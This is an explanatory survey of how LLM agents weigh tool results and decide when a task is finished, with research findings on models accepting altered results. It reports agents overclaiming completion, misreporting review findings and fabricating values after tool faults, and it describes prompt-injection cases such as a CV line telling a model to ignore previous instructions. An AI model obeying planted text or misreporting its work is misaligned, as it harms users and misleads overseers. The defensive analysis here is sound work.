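# Trust in Tool Results and Evidence of Task Completion in LLM Agents

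## Background: tool results, state and stopping in an agent loop

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) uses tools, such as a file editor, a web search or a database query, to work towards a goal over many steps. The model itself only turns text into text, so any information it gets about the world during a task comes through those tools. Some of that information is wrong, out of date or written by someone who wants to misuse the agent. Developers must therefore decide which tool results the agent may treat as true, which it may act on, and what evidence it must produce before a task counts as finished.

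"Trust" has two meanings here. A security engineer who calls data trusted usually means that no outsider could have influenced it, while a user means that it is true. Data can meet either standard without meeting the other, so readers can't tell which one a single "trusted" label refers to.

### The loop

A language model on its own maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing afterwards. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), Foster describes an agent as placing such a model in a loop that persists and accumulates state. Developers call the software that runs this loop the runtime, or often the harness. It calls the tools, keeps the state, applies the rules and ends the run. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the arrangement as Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness).

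*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If the response is a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model responds with a message and no tool call.

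A tool result is whatever a tool call returns, such as the contents of a file, a compiler's error message, rows from a database, or a report from another agent. The runtime writes some results itself. For example, when a permission rule blocks a call in Anthropic's Agent SDK, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output.

The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the company's model, Claude, emits the name of a tool and its arguments, and the developer's application performs the operation and sends back the output. Because the runtime handles both the calls and the results, a rule that it enforces holds whatever the model writes. However, Anthropic's own servers execute a few tools, such as web search, and usually pass the output to the model before the application receives anything, so the developer's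 code usually cannot inspect those results before the model reads them.

Anthropic gives an example of a whole run in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. The model first requests the test command, and the result shows three failures. It then reads the source and test files, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it produces a message without a tool call, reporting that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass, and the runtime ends the loop.

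Everything in such a run accumulates in the model's context, the text that the model receives at each call. A long run can fill the context window, which is the maximum size of the context. Runtimes respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. The context is therefore different from the transcript, the complete record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. After compaction, a test failure from an early step may still be in the transcript but no longer in the context.

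### Where a tool result can end up

A tool result normally enters the context first. Its content can then reach four other places, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

**The model's context** has the lowest standard for admitting tool results, because agents often need to read unreliable text. An agent that repairs software must read error logs from broken programs, and a research agent must read web pages by strangers. A runtime that admitted only reliable text would leave the agent with little to work on. Admitted text can still affect every later step, because the model generates each step with that text in its context.

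The **task state** consists of the facts and records that the runtime treats as settled and bases later steps on. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a state for the coding agents behind MewDesign, a commercial design product. This state is stored outside any conversation, mostly in GitHub, where the team keeps its code. It includes the issue, plan version, exact code revision, reviews, automated test results, deployment and stored evidence. Each agent works out the state of the task from these records when it starts, so it doesn't have to rely on another agent's summary.

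Later steps rely on the task state without rechecking it, so errors in it spread. This is why updates should be checked before they are applied. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a component called the Gateway receives each proposed update along with the caller's role, the supporting evidence and the version of the state that the caller expects to change. The Gateway rejects the update and leaves the state as it was if the state has changed since that version or the caller lacks the authority. Neither a worker agent's message that it has finished nor an edit to a status file changes the state by itself.

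**Long-term memory.** Task state belongs to one task, even when it has to outlast a single session. Anthropic, for instance, has used structured files to hand a long coding job from one session to the next. Long-term memory also serves later tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a runtime that builds the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) from several modules, including memory that persists across sessions. If an agent saves a false sentence from a web page to this memory, the sentence can reappear among the standing instructions in a later session without the page it came from. Memory entries therefore need provenance, which is a record of where the data came from and what happened to it afterwards.

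A tool result may supply an argument of a later action, such as the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment or the path of a file to delete. A wrong account number does no harm until the agent pays money into it, so the right amount of caution depends on the action. The runtime receives only the finished argument, and from that string alone it cannot determine whether the user typed the account number or the model copied it from an incoming email. Some runtimes attach integrity labels to data, which record how far untrusted sources may have influenced it, so that this information is available when the agent proposes an action.

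In the auth.ts run, the model bases its statement that the work is done on the last test output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes such a statement from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Mistakes in the other four places may still come to light in later steps, but a mistaken decision to stop removes those steps.

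One result can go to several of these places at once, as the test output does. A rule strict enough for payments would keep the agent from reading most of the web, but loosening it to allow that reading would let the agent mark a task complete on the basis of any stranger's page.

### Three questions about a result

Before a result moves beyond the context, a runtime or its designer can ask:

- **Influence:** could an outsider have influenced it?
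- **Accuracy:** is it correct, and is it still current?
- **Relevance:** does it bear on the claim at issue?

The answers can differ for the same result. Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and saved its work as commit B (a commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier). The company's test server, which no outsider can reach, runs the tests on commit A by mistake and returns a log in which every test passes. Nobody has tampered with the log, and it is correct, since commit A does pass. But the agent wants to claim that commit B passes, and the log is no evidence of that. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, lists this as one of several ways sound evidence can fail to justify a step: "A correct test can be bound to the wrong commit."

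Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, define the condition precisely. They write a piece of evidence as e = (h_s, h_q, x), where x is the content, such as the lines of the log, h_q is a hash of the test suite, and h_s is a hash of the code on which the tests ran. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it. If S_t is the current code, the evidence applies to it only if h_s = h(S_t). This equation can fail even when every fact in x is true. A runtime can check it each time, because the comparison needs no judgement from a model.

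The same mismatch can also cause errors when the old log reports a failure. Gao and colleagues sketch an example in which a program shifts by 12 instead of 4. A revision corrects the shift, but the runtime then supplies the old failure log as if it came from the corrected program, and the next revision changes the shift back to 12.

Whether an old test result is inaccurate or only irrelevant depends on whether it names the version tested. A log that names commit A remains accurate because commit A never changes, although it is irrelevant to commit B. If the log records only "all tests pass", it goes out of date with the next edit. When the version is recorded, an agent can compare it with the current version instead of guessing whether the result is stale.

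Who can edit a source does not determine whether its contents are accurate. Much of a public wiki is right even though anyone can edit it, while a customer database that only staff can edit may still hold the address a customer left two years ago. An agent's observations can also be flawed without an attacker's involvement. Feng and colleagues note that they may be partial, delayed or outdated, and may come from a different environment from the one the agent is meant to change.

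Relevance is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an irrelevant result often looks like evidence of success. Pang and colleagues give the example of a deployment request, which asks a server to put a new version of a program into service. The server returns HTTP 200, the standard code for success, which shows that it accepted the request but not that the new version is running, let alone running properly. They require separate observations of the live system to establish that.

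Each question also requires a different check. A runtime can often determine who could have influenced a result without reading it, from a list of who can write to the source. Verifying accuracy generally requires observing the world again, and relevance can be judged only after someone has stated the claim.

### Prompt injection

A tool result can steer the model as well as misinform it. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that the model will process as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system. The developer instructs the model to score a CV, but the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the application. The attack is called indirect prompt injection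 when the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text where the system will pick it up. Any web page, email or log file that an agent reads can carry such text. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately so that the database never executes the data. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks developers may never be able to rule the attack out completely. In the worst case, the attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow. Fact-checking does not prevent the attack, because a page can contain planted instructions even if all its factual claims are accurate.

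### How a run ends

*AgentLoop* (2026) observes that existing agents commonly stop because they have used up a fixed budget, reached the end of a predefined workflow or judged for themselves that they are done. A check or a person can also end a run. The reason a run ended matters to anyone who later reads the result, because a run can end without the task being done.

**The agent declares the work finished.** The basic loop ends only when the model responds without a tool call, and the runtime then returns control to the user. Bolin notes that this final message may also be a question to the user, so it shows only that the model has stopped calling tools. An agent is overclaiming when it reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do.

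An agent loop can run until a completion predicate holds, which is a machine-checkable condition that the designer fixes in advance. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language whose compiler checks them, and continues until the compiler reports success or the step budget runs out. The paper's pseudocode, however, returns success when the model declares success in its message. This leaves the decision to the model, a difference that is easy to miss in a design document.

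Some checks are more reliable than the agent's own claim but less reliable than a compiler. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a goal such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn, a separate model reads the goal and the conversation and judges whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. This model doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only from what the working agent has put in the conversation. For a more reliable check, a user can install a script that runs at the same point. Both are completion gates, steps at which the runtime can reject the agent's claim that it has finished. A gate can err by letting unfinished work through (a false pass) or by rejecting finished work (a false alarm).

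**A budget runs out.** The basic loop doesn't guarantee that the model will ever stop calling tools, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* points out, so runtimes limit turns, money or time. With a limit of two turns, the auth.ts run would have ended before the edit. When a run reaches its turn limit, Anthropic's runtime returns a result of the type "error_max_turns", and OpenAI's raises an error. The runtime in *MANTA* (2026) instead forces one last model call without tools, which must answer from the evidence gathered so far. It also records why the run stopped, which is essential because a forced answer can read exactly like a finished one.

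A user can stop a run by interrupting it or clearing its goal. Some loops end only when a person stops them. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes routines that handle incoming bug reports on a schedule, where each task exits when it meets its goal but the routine continues until someone turns it off. OpenAI's *Running agents* advises developers to treat a pause for human approval as an interruption and resume from the same state, since the run has not ended and the action that needs approval has not yet happened.

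## What compilers, tests, databases, web pages and other agents can each establish

A tool result directly supports only a narrow claim about what one program returned for one input at one time. For example, a log of ten passing tests supports the claim that those tests passed on the code the test runner loaded. It supports the wider claim that a bug is gone only if at least one of the tests would have caught it. The table gives the narrow claim for seven common sources, and its last two columns treat accuracy and influence separately.

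| Source | What produces the result | Claim it can support | How it goes wrong | Who could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | A program that applies the fixed rules of a programming language | This version of the code follows those rules | It reads the wrong version, or the code switches some checks off | Anyone who can edit the code, its dependencies or the build settings, including the agent |
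| Test runner | A program that runs chosen tests and compares outcomes with expected ones | These tests passed or failed on this version, in this environment | The tests miss the fault, fail at random or never run | The same people, plus whoever controls the tests or the services they call |
| Database query | Database software that looks up stored records | The records visible to this account held these values at this time | A record is false or old, or the query asks for the wrong thing | Anyone who can write to a field that the query returns |
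| File read | The operating system | The file contained this text at this time | The path is wrong, the read stops early, or the text is false | Anyone who can write to the file, including the agent |
| Web page or search result | A remote server, or a search engine's ranking and excerpts | The page contained this text when the tool fetched it | The text is false, old or out of context, or the search misses better pages | The page's author, its commenters, and anyone who games the search ranking |
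| Report from another agent | A language model, working from that agent's context | The other agent reported this | The report omits, misreads or invents work | Anyone who wrote text that the other agent read |
| The agent's own statement | The model that did the work | The agent describes its work this way | The errors in the work carry over into the description | Anyone who wrote text in the agent's context |

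### Compilers and test runners

A compiler translates source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker enforces one group of those rules, such as a ban on adding a number to a customer record. Both normally return the same result given the same files, version and settings, so anyone can repeat the check. But code can compile without a warning and still charge every customer twice. An agent can also get a clean result by changing what the checker covers. In Python, for instance, the comment "type: ignore" makes a type checker skip the errors on that line.

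A test runner executes the code, so it can catch a bug such as a double charge if someone has written a test for it. The result also depends on the test data and any outside services the tests use. Some runners report success when they find no tests to run. Even when every test runs and passes, behavior the tests don't cover could still be wrong.

Software called a formatter usually turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines formatters that distort a correct result before the agent reads it. A second model that checks the agent's answer against the same text can't detect the distortion. Signing the output doesn't solve this. The paper cites NabaOS, which checks agents' claims against signed tool receipts and whose author concedes that a receipt stays valid when the data behind it is wrong.

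### Databases, files and web pages

A database, a file system and a web server usually return the text they hold without altering it, but what that text proves depends on who wrote it and when. A query for a customer's address shows only which address the company has on record. An empty result is harder to interpret because many databases filter records by the querying account's permissions. If a search for an order returns no rows, the order may not exist, or the agent's account may not be able to see it.

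The same caution applies to files. A file called test-results.txt that contains the words "all tests pass" shows only that someone, possibly the agent itself at an earlier step, wrote those words.

Web pages have the widest range of authors, but some are the best available source for a particular claim. For example, a software maker's documentation is good evidence of what the maker promises. When an agent searches the web, the search engine chooses which pages to show and which sentences to excerpt. Failing to find a report of a security flaw is weak evidence that the flaw does not exist.

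### Reports from agents

An agent receives another agent's report through the same channel as a compiler message, but a model wrote the report. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic groups the output of subagents (agents that a main agent starts for part of a job) with documents and search results. The main agent should treat all of these as information to evaluate, without giving them the authority of a user's instructions.

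How much an agent's report adds as evidence depends on which parts of it the runtime can check. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) sorts the links in a record of an agent's work by whether the runtime logged them, the agent declared them, or a person or model inferred them afterwards. A logged link might connect a command to its output, while a declared link might connect a sentence to the page the agent cites for it. If a subagent reports that it ran the tests, the runtime can look for the command in its own log. But a person or model has to judge whether a cited page supports the sentence, because a log can't settle that.

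Other components can sometimes report an agent's condition more accurately than the agent can. A crashed agent cannot report its crash, so the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) lets a supervisor, the component that runs the agent's process, mark it as crashed. This overrides the agent's last report until the agent sends a new event. Another agent's observation does not override the report. If a peer's calls to the agent keep timing out, the server records this next to the agent's own report so that an operator can see the disagreement.

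Agreement between agents can also mislead. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that two distinct sources are not necessarily independent. For example, two research agents that read the same mistaken web page will confirm each other's error. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) points out that authenticating a message shows who wrote it, but not whether the writer was honest or accurate.

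An agent's statement that it has finished at best restates results already in the context, and agents sometimes claim more than those results support. For a runtime checking whether the tests passed, the test log is therefore better evidence than the agent's description of it.

### Results that mix text from several sources

The rows of the table overlap in practice, because one result often contains text from several authors. Willison (2025), a software developer, describes a scenario from General Analysis in which a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The assistant reads them from a database hosted by Supabase, through an account that bypasses the database's row-by-row access rules. One customer has filed a ticket that contains instructions for the assistant. The database correctly returns what the customer typed, so the result is an accurate record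 of the ticket that also contains an attempt to take over the agent.

Supabase wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow embedded commands. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), this and other guardrails reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data.

Compiler output also mixes sources, but less obviously. A compiler message may quote the line that it rejects (Roy, 2026, *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*). If that line contains a stranger's comment, the comment reaches the model inside a message from a well-tested program. Log files have the same property. Error messages typically include the input that caused the error, so an ordinary user of a website can put text into its logs without special access (Shah, 2026, *LogJack*).

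A runtime can handle some of these mixtures by labelling the parts separately. In FIDES, an agent security system documented by Microsoft, a tool can return several items, each with its own label, so an order number from the company's own system can have a different label from the customer's message. This fails when the parts arrive as a single string. In Microsoft's example, a stranger's bug report contains a plausible error from a linker (the program that joins compiled pieces of code) followed by an instruction to publish the project's secrets. Both are labelled "untrusted", although the error may be real and useful. Labelling by type of source can also give content too much trust. Microsoft lists internal databases among its trusted sources, and the Supabase ticket came from an internal database.

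### Published rankings of sources

Several projects have published rules for which tool results need checking. The rules matter because models often accept wrong results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), models did so more than a third of the time for each of the three tools tested.

inference-sim's *Agent Trust Boundaries* is a working standard for a software project that uses coding agents. It has three tiers:

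- **Trusted:** file reads, searches, build output and the output of linters (programs that flag suspicious code). These need no further check.
- **Verify after:** code edits and other changes to files. The agent may believe that it made the right change, so the build and the tests must run afterwards.
- **Never trust:** "all done" claims, "0 issues found" reports, and an agent's own assessments of severity or coverage. A person or a coordinating agent must evaluate the evidence independently.

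The developers wrote the tiers after three failures in their own project. In one, a subagent added a field to a data structure and reported that it had updated every place in the code that creates that structure. It had missed two, and the program silently used zero for the missing values. In another, a reviewing agent reported no critical or important issues, although its own review listed 3 critical and 18 important ones. The team lead accepted the summary without opening the review. In the third, an agent declared that a review had converged after one round, without repeating the review to check whether the fixes worked.

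These cases show why the standard grades operations and claims rather than agents. The subagent's edits belonged in the middle tier because a build could test them, but its claim to have made all the edits belonged in the lowest tier because code with a missing field can still build.

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on martinfowler.com, divides checks into computational and inferential. Computational checks, such as tests, linters and type checkers, are ordinary programs that run in milliseconds to seconds. They reliably catch structural faults like duplicate code or missing test coverage. Inferential checks use a model, such as an AI code reviewer. They are slower, cost more and can give different answers to the same question, but they can partly address faults that need judgement, such as a brute-force fix or a redundant test.

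According to the article, neither kind of check reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction. The division also reflects how repeatable a check is more than how much it proves. When a model writes the tests, the runner executes them the same way every time, but the expected values still come from the model. The article argues that developers who judge a program's behaviour mainly by such tests trust them too much.

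*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks with a program that inspects each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. AIRGuard also labels every resource by its origin, such as user input, system or organization policies, code from a verified repository or a popular package, unknown web content, local files, model-generated code, or tool output.

Each label comes with a trust tier and, where needed, constraints such as "no network access" or "inspect before execution". The paper does not rank these examples, and some overlap. For example, a web page fetched by a tool could count as unknown web content or as tool output.

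In AIRGuard, a resource's tier affects how closely the guard inspects an action, but no resource can authorize an action, whatever its tier. Only the user's task, a protected policy or explicit consent can give permission. For example, installation instructions in a popular package can help the agent install it, but they don't permit the agent to change the computer's startup settings. The guard treats permission granted in a web page or tool output as invalid.

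Qin and colleagues tested whether the same policy would work as text in the model's prompt. On 150 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a defence, 17% with the policy in the prompt and 4% with the guard enforcing it. The guard also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 86% to 75%.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) ranks sources in a strict order, from least to most trusted: tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input, and system instructions. Data from several sources takes the lowest level among them. Tool descriptions rank lowest because an outside server often supplies them and can use them to manipulate the agent. The order does not depend on whether the data is accurate, so a date the user misremembers still outranks a signed response from the calendar service.

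### Why security and reliability schemes disagree

The disagreement is clearest for build output. inference-sim puts it in the top tier, while Microsoft's FIDES by default treats any tool output that a developer has not labelled, including build logs, as untrusted.

Security designers have to plan for an attacker who chooses when to act, because a build log can be correct on ten thousand ordinary runs and carry a planted instruction on the one run the attacker has prepared. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists the output of a tampered test runner among the channels through which instructions can reach a coding agent. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies projects in which different teams run different components, and argues that a test service has the authority to report its own state but not to direct changes on another team's computer. In its experiments, agents followed the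 same planted text far more often when it came back as diagnostic feedback than when it sat in a static file. The usual reliability of diagnostics thus makes them more useful to an attacker. Distrusting all tool output by default also means that a developer who forgets to label a tool gets too much caution rather than too little.

That caution can block legitimate work. In FIDES, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless something explicitly removes it, and a developer can set the file-writing tool to refuse untrusted contexts. A coding agent with both settings and an unlabelled compiler could compile once and then be unable to edit the code without asking a person.

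The case for the reliability order begins with ordinary mistakes, such as inference-sim's three failures, none of which involved an attacker. The team needed a result that could expose an error in another result. A search of the code can reveal that a subagent missed two places, whereas asking the subagent again may only produce the same claim. A scheme that marks the search and the claim as equally untrusted gives the runtime no basis for choosing between them. The weakness of the reliability order is that it assumes nobody has tampered with the tools or files.

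The two orders also rank summaries differently. A FIDES result normally inherits the most restrictive label among its inputs, so a model's summary of trusted documents would still count as trusted even if the model got every figure wrong. The label correctly records that no outsider influenced the summary. In inference-sim's order, if the same summary claimed to cover everything, that claim would belong in the lowest tier.

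Anthropic's guidance says Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Claude should treat instructions inside either one only as information. A compiler error about line 40 can therefore guide the next edit, but a sentence in the same output that tells the agent to delete a folder has no authority. A runtime can make the same distinction by recording separately how well each result supports the claim at issue and who could have written it.

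### Old, partial and missing results

Even a result from a good source goes out of date, at a rate that depends on the subject. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) contrasts stock prices, which an agent may need to fetch again within seconds or minutes, with a list of United Nations members, which can stay valid for a year. A single expiry time for all tool results would be too long for stock prices or too short for the membership list.

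Models do not reliably notice on their own that a tool result is old. In an experiment in *TRAP* (2026), an agent received an old result again during a later task. The original result included its age and the version of the state it described. Without these fields, the agent acted on a highly stale result in all ten trials, while with them it avoided the wrong action in four of ten. Ten trials is a small sample, but the six failures with the fields present suggest that a visible timestamp is not enough.

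A result's scope can cause similar trouble, because the result rarely lists what was left out. After its subagent's failure, the inference-sim project told its developers to search the code for the structure's name followed by an opening brace, the usual way to create one in the programming language Go. This search finds every match in the folders it covers, but it misses empty structures created with different syntax. Finding no further matches therefore doesn't prove that there are no further places to update. To use the result safely, the runtime has to store it with the search pattern and the folders searched.

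A wrong result from engineering software can end up in a manufactured part. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through the redesign of a cold plate, a metal plate with coolant channels that keeps a battery from overheating. The agent must replace eight channels, each 1.5 mm wide, with twelve channels of 1.6 mm. The design program saves the file and reports success, but the width in the file may still be 1.5 mm. Later, the agent simulates the temperature using a mesh, which divides the plate's shape into small cells. If the simulation still uses the old plate's mesh, it can finish and produce a well-formed report about the wrong design.

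Wang and colleagues conclude that return codes, a file's existence and matching names "are not engineering facts". The runtime would have to measure the channels in the saved file and confirm that the mesh came from that file before accepting the change.

Sometimes the runtime cannot make the measurement, perhaps because a file will not open or a server does not respond. Wang and colleagues handle this with two lists: V holds violations confirmed by reliable observations, and U holds required facts that are still unknown. Any entry in V produces a negative decision, with U kept on record. If V is empty but U is not, the decision is HOLD or UNRESOLVED. A positive decision requires both lists to be empty, along with any further conditions for that kind of decision. If a test server times out during a coding task, a runtime that checks only for failures would find none and could accept the work.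 Under this rule, the missing test result goes into U and prevents a positive decision.

The rule works only if the lists are right. If nobody has listed the channel width as a required fact, its absence cannot trigger a hold. In one of the paper's tests, an adapter (the code that translates between the runtime and an engineering tool) reported a match even though a recorded fact showed a mismatch. The prototype allowed no hazardous changes in 29 test cases. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that it followed its specification in those cases, not as an estimate of how safe it would be in a factory.

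## How often models accept wrong tool results

Runtime checks matter more because models don't reliably reject wrong tool results on their own. In experiments where researchers deliberately altered tool results, agents usually noticed when a tool reported an error, but they often repeated wrong results that looked normal.

### Adoption and override rates

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* covers 14 models and three tools. The researchers altered only the content that affected the answer:

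- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support one plausible wrong answer per question, such as naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor.
- **Sub-agent.** Agents summarized documents from a sub-agent's five-sentence reports, without access to the text. Each report contained one false headline claim. For example, the report on the paper that introduced the Transformer, a neural network built on a mechanism called attention, described it as using convolution instead.
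- **Code executor.** Agents evaluated 300 arithmetic expressions by running code. The researchers scaled every number in the output up or down by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases with false tool content in which the agent used that content in its final answer. A high rate does not prove overreliance, because tools exist to supply information the model lacks. An agent that does not know who won yesterday's election has good reason to accept a search result.

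The override rate therefore counts adoption only on items that the model can answer without the tool, meaning that it was right in at least two of three attempts. In those cases the tool result displaced a correct answer. The averages for plausible errors were:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
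| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A model may sensibly prefer a search result to its memory when a fact changes often, but the override rate was still 53.9% on questions whose answers never change. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

The agents adopted less plausible errors less often. When the search results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that had the right sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed.

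The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and override from 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is too small to rank the models, but all four often gave up correct answers.

The highest rates came from delegated reading, in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report with one decisive sentence altered. They adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time, with an override rate of 91.9%. The agents saw only the report, not the documents, and without the report they answered 40.3% of the questions correctly. With four options, random guessing would produce at least two correct answers in three attempts about 16% of the time, so some of the correct answers counted as overridden were probably lucky guesses. The result mainly shows that an agent can rarely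 correct a report when it cannot see the source.

Errors also combine across tools. In 54 tasks, agents had to look up a literary fact, convert it to a number using a table, and calculate with that number. Accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned wrong results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent doing the lookup and 19.8% with web search.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also found that agents given persistently misleading tool feedback can do worse than agents given no tool evidence.

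### Does the tool format itself persuade the model?

In the arithmetic test, six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the code executor, but 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers in the prompt. This suggests that models defer to the tool itself. For web search and sub-agent reports, however, the models adopted wrong claims about as often when the user supplied the text as when the tool did.

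Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to report the color code assigned to an item or abstain. The model adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code came from a tool result, and in none of 22 when it came from an earlier assistant message. In a later experiment, the model was told in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text. It then adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the text did. A runtime therefore can't reliably make a model sceptical of a tool result by presenting it as plain text.

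### Doubts that do not reach the user

Some agents recognized that a result might be wrong and used it anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* examines the reasoning that models produced before their final answers. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from the code executor, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases. Their reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of cases.

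GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4% to 15% of cases, but only summaries of their reasoning were available. The count includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so not every mention expressed suspicion that the answer was wrong.

These doubts rarely appeared in the final answers. Across web search and the code executor, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning about it. Muse-Glimmer-30B produced most of those warnings, and without that model the figure was 1.5%. A user or runtime that reads only the final answer will therefore miss most of the doubts the model expressed earlier.

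### Announced and silent failures

A tool failure is loud if the tool reports an error, and silent if the tool returns a wrong result in the normal format. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two in 1,920 trials with six models. The 24 tasks included travel booking, trading and work with files. Three of the four faults were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth silently altered a returned value, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60%. Each fault occurred once per trial, and later calls worked normally.

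A separate model then read the agent's next response without being told whether there had been a fault. Agents treated a loud failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a silent one in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. In some of the silent-failure trials, agents may therefore have reported a problem that they would have reported even if the call had worked.

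Silent failures had little effect on the final state of the environment. Runs with a silent failure ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. Kraishan explains that when the agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes its report but not what it does to the environment. A check of the final database would miss such an error.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined what agents told the user after a fault. Four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server in 2,100 runs with faults. Depending on the model, 19% to 68% of runs ended with a correct answer and 6% to 26% with a confident fabrication.

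"Fabrication" here means any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, so it includes values the agent calculated from incomplete data rather than made up. In one run, a file read returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Partial data of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs, and 78.1% ended without a stated result. The researchers then varied only what the same failed call returned, to test whether the content of the result caused the difference. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% with an explicit denial. A tool that can't return all of the data should therefore report the failure instead of returning a fragment that looks complete.

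Longer reasoning has mixed effects. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, and in the overreliance study two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors when they reasoned first. However, Kraishan found that reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. This may be because Kraishan counted only faults that the agent wrote about, so a model that noticed a fault without mentioning it would count as missing it.

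### When the check is wrong too

An agent can respond to doubt by checking again, but the second result may contain the same error. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested this with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. After a tool runs correctly, a program between the agent and the tool alters the result but leaves the source table intact. For example, the agent might receive the highest revenue in a table with the wrong store's name. The agent can recover by going back to the original rows.

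Three agent frameworks running a GPT model succeeded on 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when tool results were unaltered. Altering the results lowered task success by 26 to 39 percentage points.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers controlled the evidence available on a second attempt. Agents first received a wrong result, then either started again or reviewed their earlier work. With clean evidence, 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When every copy of the relevant value was wrong, neither method succeeded in any of 48 runs.

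Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which later results could be wrong as well. In 101 of them, agents checked the data and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned altered evidence, so the agents had nothing they could use to correct the error. A log showing that an agent "verified" a result is therefore weak evidence that the result is correct, unless the log also shows where the data used to check it came from.

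### Showing the model a reliability label

A runtime can label a result and leave the model to decide what to do with it. This is weaker than having the runtime enforce the label by blocking an action.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels. The models adopted the false results 75.4% of the time without a label, 70.3% with a "Low" label and 74.9% with a "High" label. Without the instruction, none of the labels had a significant average effect. The researchers labelled only false results, so the experiment can't show whether a "Low" label also makes models reject correct ones.

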